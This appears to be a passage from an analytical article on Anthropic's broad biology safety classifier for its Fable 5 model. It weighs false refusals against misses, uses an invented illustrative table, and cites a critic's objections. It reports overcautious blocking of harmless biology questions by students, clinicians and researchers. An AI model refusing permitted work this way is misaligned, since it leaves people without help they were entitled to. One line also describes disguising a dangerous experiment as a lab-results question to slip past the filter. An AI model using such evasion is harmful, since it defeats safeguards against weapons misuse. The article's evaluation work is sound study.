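Anthropic's figure counts all biology fallbacks, correct or mistaken, though Punto Informatico reported the change as an 85% cut in blocks on harmless queries. The figure doesn't directly measure misses. The table shows why, using invented numbers for 10,000 biology requests, 100 of which the gate should block.

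| Gate | Total flagged | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,098 | 98 | 9,000 |
| Same classifier, looser threshold | 1,365 | 80 | 1,285 |
| Retrained classifier | 1,365 | 98 | 1,267 |

Each change cuts flags by 85% and false refusals by about 86%. Loosening the threshold raises misses from 2 to 20, because the old classifier gave some harmful requests lower scores than some harmless ones. The retrained classifier ranks the requests better, so misses stay at 2. A developer could then set a somewhat stricter threshold and have fewer errors of both kinds than at launch.

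Anthropic's diagram shows a boundary moving along a line from harmless to harmful content, which by itself would mean a looser threshold. The retraining Anthropic describes could also have made the classifier more accurate. If the new classifier still blocks everything it should and the test traffic was the same, the large reduction means that at least 85% of the original fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable.

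Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. When an honest chemist asks for help with a new drug and gets a less capable model, the company therefore counts a correct block, even though the chemist would call it a false refusal. A company can lower its official false positive rate by widening the scope, even if the classifier makes the same decisions.

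Anthropic could test whether the classifier itself improved by running both versions on the same labelled requests. It would adjust the old version's threshold until both refused the same share of harmless requests, then compare how many harmful ones each missed. It would also need to test both versions on new attacks, because detailed exemptions give attackers something to imitate. For example, someone might present a dangerous experiment as a question about a patient's lab results.

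Anthropic has not published a miss rate for either version. In September, it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. As of September 2026, its help pages say biology is among the subjects with the lowest false positive rates, but give no figures. No outside researcher seems to have published a repeat of the exam-question test since the update, or an estimate of misses.

### Was the broad filter justified?

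Anthropic mainly argues that a narrower filter wasn't ready, and that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, people with biology questions lost little, because they would have been using an older model during that time anyway, and everyone else got the new one sooner.

The company also argues that dangerous work is hard to recognise in biology. Researchers who make live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can disguise their work as such research. With a wide safety margin, they must make a request look much less like biology before it passes, so blocking some harmless questions may help stop them.

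The value of sending all biology requests to an older model depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, doing so would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous request were about 10,000 times as bad as downgrading an answer. A miss that led to a biological weapon could be that bad, but most misses would not lead to one. According to the system card, the model fell short of the company's threshold for help with *novel* weapons, but this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

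The answers students got were probably not much worse, since an older model can explain natural selection well. The interruption could matter more, because in the exam-question test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, a block produced an error message with no fallback answer. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated task. A clinician asking about an unusual combination of symptoms had more to lose from a weaker model, and researchers had the most to lose because they were most likely to need the abilities that made the new model risky.

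*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist's guest post for Cremieux, objects to the precedent set by Fable 5's launch filter. The biologist argues that if every new model had this filter, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and a past interest in biology might get all of someone's questions refused. No published test measures that last effect, but it is possible in principle because the classifiers also read a user's saved memory. The biologist also thinks that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk without showing enough competence in biology, and that these claims could lead to regulation that slows the search for treatments.

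The comparison with a delayed launch weakens the longer a restriction lasts. Students and clinicians waited about two months for the update, and the export order prevented everyone from using the model for nearly three weeks of that time. Professional researchers were still waiting in September. Some can apply for verified access to other Claude models, but for the rest, the relevant comparison is now with a more precise filter, which Anthropic says it is still working on.
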